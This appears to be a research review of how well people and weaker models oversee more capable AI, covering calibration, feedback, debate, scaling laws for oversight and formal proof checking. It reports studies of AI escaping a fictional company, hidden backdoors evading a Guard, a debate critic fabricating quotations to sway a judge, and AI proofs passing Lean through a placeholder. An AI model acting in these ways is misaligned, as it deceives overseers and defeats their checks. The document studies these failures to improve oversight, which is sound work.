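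Telling people that ChatGPT gets 68% of these problems right would probably correct most of the overestimate, but it would not help them find the wrong answers. In the second experiment, AI users averaged 86% confidence in their right answers and 83% in their wrong ones. Their discrimination, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 62%, where 50% means none. People without AI scored 61%. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

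People sometimes underestimate how well they did. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people estimated how many of six test questions they had answered correctly. On average they guessed too low in all five conditions, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions. The differences between people who had used AI and people who had not were small enough to be due to chance. Test difficulty may affect these estimates more than AI use does.

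### Giving up "I don't know"

In most of these experiments people have to choose an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer, and counted how often they did so on film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people wrote "I don't know", or something equivalent, on 36% of questions without AI and on 6% when they could ask the AI. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the figures were 35% and 1%.

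Paying people for accuracy changed this only a little. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment with these payments, people with AI were right on 17% of questions and declined 2%, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI were right on 33% and declined 21%, a loss of about 8 cents. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time, and people without AI declined 41% of the time.

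Someone who has found chatbots usually right has a good reason to give the chatbot's answer instead of declining. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that doing so can't have been sensible delegation in their experiment, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually correct. Their result is better evidence about whether people can tell when an AI is guessing. The participants did not recognise that it was guessing about small visual details in films, and its replies contained little to warn them.

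Asking about confidence may also change behaviour. In the experiment that asked for a confidence rating after each answer, people with neither AI nor payments declined only 17% of questions, compared with at least 32% in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that asking for ratings encouraged people to guess.

### What feedback teaches

The trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* tests separately whether people know how good an AI is and whether they know when it is wrong. On some questions, an AI could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer. The team could only choose beforehand whether to mute it, and could base that choice only on the AI's record and the topic. On other questions, the team wrote down its own answer, saw what its two AIs suggested and then decided, so it could judge each answer separately.

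Players learned the right answers as they played and made good use of the AIs' records. Recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted an AI. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their AIs left on, and these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Most muted too late, though, usually after the AI had shown its weakness. In one game, an AI was given a clue about a large-headed man with a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Without hearing the right answer, the team would have had little reason to do so, because Willy Wonka sounds plausible.

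Players also got better at judging answers they could see. When their two AIs disagreed, players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 88% over the tournament. This suggests they learned something about when each AI fails. But each round had a different theme, and no team played without learning the answers, so feedback may not fully explain the improvement.

Testing the effect of hiding answers requires one group that learns the answers and another that doesn't. Jones and colleagues ran such a comparison with students and found that feedback made an always-wrong assistant less persuasive. Those students only had to learn that the assistant was bad. When an AI is right about half the time, people need more than a poor opinion of it to know which answers to accept.

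Shaw and Nave tested that harder case in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and an optional chatbot that they had secretly set to be right on some and wrong on others. In their first experiment, people were right on about 46% of puzzles without AI, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Shaw told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that people who consulted it followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. In the third experiment, with 450 people, half earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither:

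| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20% | 42% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

People with money and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers and followed more of the right ones, so they were not simply more suspicious. They were about 5.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, compared with 1.6 times for the others. If every rejected wrong answer was replaced with the right one, people with the higher ratio would do better than if they accepted everything, as long as the AI was right less than about 84% of the time. For people with the lower ratio, that limit would be about 62%.

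In the last row of the table, people who got money and feedback also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, so much of their improvement probably came from thinking harder about the puzzles rather than from learning about the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also gave the money and the feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback is the more likely cause, because payment alone did little in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, but those participants were doing quite different tasks.

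Even then, people accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, and they were no less confident on puzzles where it was wrong than on those where it was right. Feedback is also much better at teaching people how often an AI is wrong than when it is wrong. Someone who sees 100 marked answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time can estimate its accuracy to within a few percentage points, but will have seen only about five mistakes to learn from in judging what the next one might look like.

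## From these experiments to AI that no expert can check

Researchers can't test how experts use an AI's answers to questions that no person can answer, because nobody could score the results. Instead they study people who know less than today's experts, and assume that these people treat a chatbot much as experts will one day treat an AI that knows more than they do. If that assumption is right, a method that helps novices now should help experts later.

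Cotra expected the results of sandwiching to carry over in this way. If a method worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of skill, she saw no particular reason for it to fail once AI moved from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. One researcher who commented on the proposal wanted anyone making this argument to list the conditions that held in the experiment and that its success might have depended on. Five seem important:

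- Experts who face a stronger AI are ignorant in much the same way as novices are now.
- Future AI makes mistakes like those of present AI.
- Questions with agreed answers resemble questions without them.
- The results hold as the gap in ability widens.
- Participants try as hard, and have as much at stake, as people who use AI in earnest.

### What experts know that novices don't

A participant comparing two Lojban translations doesn't know what a good argument about Lojban looks like, whereas a mathematician knows what a particular proof has to do even if they could never have found it. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that human arguments have a "smell", from which experienced mathematicians can judge how convincing an argument is before they check its steps. Part of a good smell is a clear account of which step overcomes the main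 difficulty. If the strategy is clear, a wrong sign in one line can probably be repaired.

On this point, experiments with novices underestimate experts. But mathematicians learned to judge whether a proof "smells" right from the work of human authors, whose deep mistakes tend to come with superficial ones. Klowden and Tao note that AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain a blunder that any student would avoid. They also expect some AI to produce "odorless" proofs, which may be correct but give the reader little insight. An expert who relies on smell and notices nothing wrong is closer to the position of a patient who finds a chatbot's advice fluent.

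Experts can still find errors in work at the edge of their field. *First Proof* is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and in its second round two or three mathematicians refereed each AI proof. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which set aside the weakest of the four AI systems, 13 of the remaining 16 proofs were flawed and the referees had found 24 separate errors, though nobody knows how many they missed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI whose output included errors that the researchers had planted. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time, but they rarely revised their own ratings, so even experts may recognise a bad output without acting on it.

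Experts will also be worse off than today's novices because they will have much less to look up. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' web-research experiment could look up contract law because somebody had already written about it. When nobody has answered an expert's question, any method that works by helping people find existing knowledge will lose much of its value.

### Mistakes that are rarer and harder to see

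Many of the participants who overcame a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 did so because the chatbot contradicted itself. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often. People also don't always notice contradictions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators had trouble detecting them in AI answers, and that fluent, well-organised replies made evaluators more likely to fill in gaps and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration.

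*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a subtler mistake. An AI system proved a result about algebraic groups that was not in the literature, in 44 minutes. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. The system's rules required it to quote in full every result it cited, which would have meant copying from the book, so it cited a survey of the book instead. The survey's version of the theorem left out the part that the proof needed. The mistake was small and easy to repair, but a reader who looked up the citation would have found a real theorem on the right subject and might not have noticed that part of it was missing.

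The same notes describe OSVerify, a system in which one AI proposes possible errors in a proof and another judges whether each is real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them once they were pointed out, and the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify found an error in it that affected three places.

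The break-even ratio also rises as errors become rarer. It is 99 for an AI that is right 99% of the time, so reviewers have a much easier task in experiments where the AI is wrong on a quarter or half of the questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. People who compare several AIs therefore learn less from agreement between them, which was the sign that trivia players relied on most.

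### Questions that experts have already settled

Questions with an answer key usually come with evidence that a person can follow, such as a passage, a calculation or an input that makes a program fail. Debate and cross-examination work by showing the judge this evidence. Experiments with answer keys leave out questions that may have no such evidence, so they favour these methods.

In the three pairings of models where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. On the programming problems, the critic could name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could work through that input. Elasky and colleagues describe creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as fuzzier fields, where nobody can check an answer by running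 a program. They hypothesize that their result would carry over to such fields, but they have not shown it.

Carlsmith makes a related distinction between experimental and conceptual research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay about using AI to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some conceptual claims can't be shown by experiment, such as the claim that a list of the ways an AI might deceive its developers is complete. Carlsmith considers having humans think about conceptual work a comparatively weak way to evaluate it.

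Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else. This order is sensible, but it still assumes that methods developed on questions with checkable answers will work on questions without them.

The assumption is safer for some unanswered questions than for others. An open problem in mathematics may be unsolved only because nobody has found the proof, and mathematicians will recognise it once someone does. Hidden-answer experiments are a reasonable guide to questions like that, but a much poorer guide to questions on which well-informed people would still disagree after hearing every argument.

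### How supervision changes as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful supervision depends on the difference in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises. They had AI models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven.

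They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' replies. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are. An experiment that tests only one gap in ability can't show which part of this curve it is on.

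The table gives their predictions for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the Guard's:

| Game | What the Guard does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Picks the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |

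The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses in debate would be right half the time. In all four games, the rates fall further as the Houdini gets stronger.

These predictions already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works only 51% of the time. In the simplest version of the theory, extra steps helped only in games that favour the Guard when both sides are equally capable.

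Some of the results are more encouraging. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. More capable models were more likely to write a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger AI's misdeeds will be harder to detect, although the backdoors were often obvious to people.

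The direction of the main result is more believable than the percentages. No people played, the Houdinis misbehaved only because researchers told them to, and the predictions extend straight lines, assuming skill never levels off. Nobody has placed human experts on this scale, so a gap of 400 points doesn't correspond to any particular future AI.

Newer work suggests that debate may help only when the gap is moderate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models on the verdicts of an AI judge. Extra rounds of debate did not help the normal judge, but they did help when the researchers weakened it by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. However, the weakened judge was much less reliable as training went on. The paper also describes a critic that routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the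 other model had misread the problem, and that easily swayed the judge.

This fits with earlier results. When Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judges, only a judge of middling ability gained from debate, and judges in Elasky and colleagues' study gained only when they checked the critic's claims. A judge may need to be weak enough to benefit from help and strong enough to use it. Jiang and colleagues assume something similar in their theory, in which a judge with no ability of its own picks between two answers at random. If debate works only in a middle range, it could succeed with today's novices and still fail with experts facing a far stronger AI.

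Some methods don't have to get weaker as the gap between the AI and its reviewer grows. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a reviewer who can't follow an AI's whole argument but can check small pieces of it. If a false claim would fail at least half of the possible checks, and the reviewer picks five at random and makes no mistakes, the claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five, however clever the AI is. A well-known quick test of whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly works this way.

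The reviewer's own mistakes limit how many checks are useful. If they carry out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five checks about 90% of the time, and more checks would lower that rate. The guarantee also depends on how many checks a false claim would fail. In a conference schedule with 50 requirements and one conflict, a single random check finds the conflict 2% of the time.

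For claims of this kind, researchers would only need to measure how reliably people carry out the checks, which they can do now. They wouldn't need to assume that novices resemble experts. But somebody has to work out how often a false claim would fail the checks, and nobody knows how to do that for most legal or medical claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested only AI models, and the answers that the reviewing model accepted without revision were not consistently more accurate than the rest.

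### Effort and stakes

In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model, a person's reliability depends on effort, expertise, fatigue and how demanding each check is. Most participants in hidden-answer experiments spent a few minutes on each question for modest pay, while experts deciding whether to rely on an important result might spend months. Bonuses made little difference in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, but a bonus can't give someone an expert's training or a reputation to protect.

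Important AI results do attract scrutiny, though unevenly. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. They found no surviving confirmed error of substance in any main result. However, the assessments differed in depth, and reviewers had only partly checked several of the results the proofs depend on.

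Routine work gets much less scrutiny. Klowden and Tao write that the newest papers in some fields run to more than a hundred pages, and that referees don't always check them line by line unless the result is especially important. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* adds that AI can now produce papers much faster than people can referee them. So laboratory studies may underestimate how well people check a single crucial answer and overestimate how well they check one of hundreds in a month. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same total time to review either five answers or fifty.

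There is little real-world use to compare the experiments with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. It also reports no known research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output.

### When the AI passes the experts

Once an AI is more accurate than the experts, non-experts can still question it and stop when they are convinced, but the experts can no longer say whether the non-experts were right to be convinced. A method that leads people to accept more of the AI's correct answers could even look like a failure wherever the experts are wrong. Researchers have several partial substitutes for scoring by experts.

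One approach is to keep an AI that experts still surpass and test it with weaker participants. Researchers could try the same method on the same physics questions with school pupils, undergraduates and doctoral students, and see whether its benefit shrinks as the gap between participants and the AI grows. A steady benefit in all three groups would be better evidence than any single result, although it might not hold for gaps wider than those tested. Cotra also suggested helping both novices and experts with the same tools and comparing their answers. If the tools work, the two groups should reach similar answers, though they could also agree because the tools mislead them in the same way.

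Weaker AI models are much cheaper participants than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers more than 75,000 judgements by AI models and 507 by people. Debate helped the people but gave most of the models no comparable gain, so weaker models are poor substitutes for people. They are more useful for comparing methods that AI will carry out.

The tests of OSVerify deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that a checker cannot reliably judge. On 94 AI solutions to research-level problems, they measured how many invalid proofs each method could reject while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. A weak model that judged each proof once caught none. With the same model, a vote among 16 attempts caught 36%, and having one copy propose errors and another confirm them caught 58%, which still left about two in five invalid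 proofs undetected.

Researchers can also withhold a text from the judge. The answer key then stays reliable no matter how capable the AI becomes, but withholding a text is a poor way to simulate a lack of expertise.

Machine-checked answers are the best substitute where they exist. A program such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to know beforehand whether the theorem is true. Researchers could put experts in the novices' position by giving mathematicians an AI's proof in ordinary prose, not telling them whether the formal version passed the check, and asking how confident they are that the proof is right. None of the experiments described so far did this, and it would directly test whether experts behave like novices when an AI surpasses them.

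The weak point of formal proof checking is the translation into formal language. Fermat's Last Theorem says that certain equations have no solutions in positive whole numbers. Klowden and Tao note that if an AI's formal version allowed zero, the AI could produce a valid proof that the theorem is false. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI proofs that Lean had accepted, because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. In a benchmark it also describes, automatic filters rejected most of the AI translations that Lean accepted, and expert reviewers then removed more errors. Experts therefore still have to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Outside mathematics and software, few questions have a formal version.

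Forecasts are another substitute. Nobody knows the answer when participants decide whether to believe the AI, so experts can take part on the same terms as everyone else, and researchers can check the answers once the outcome is known. Cotra suggested using hindsight in a similar way, by comparing an AI trained on analysts' judgements of stocks with one trained on which stocks rose.

Scoring forecasts takes time and many questions. Events correctly given an 80% chance still fail to happen one time in five, so a few results can't separate good judgement from luck. Using questions about past events is quicker, but the AI may have seen the outcomes in training. Questions that resolve within months may also be a poor guide to whether people can judge an AI's advice about a policy's effects over 30 years.

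Forecasts show how much people would gain by consulting several AIs on questions that nobody can answer yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation between the models hardly changed when the researchers left out questions whose answers might have leaked into training. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with about 53% if the correlation is 0.2.
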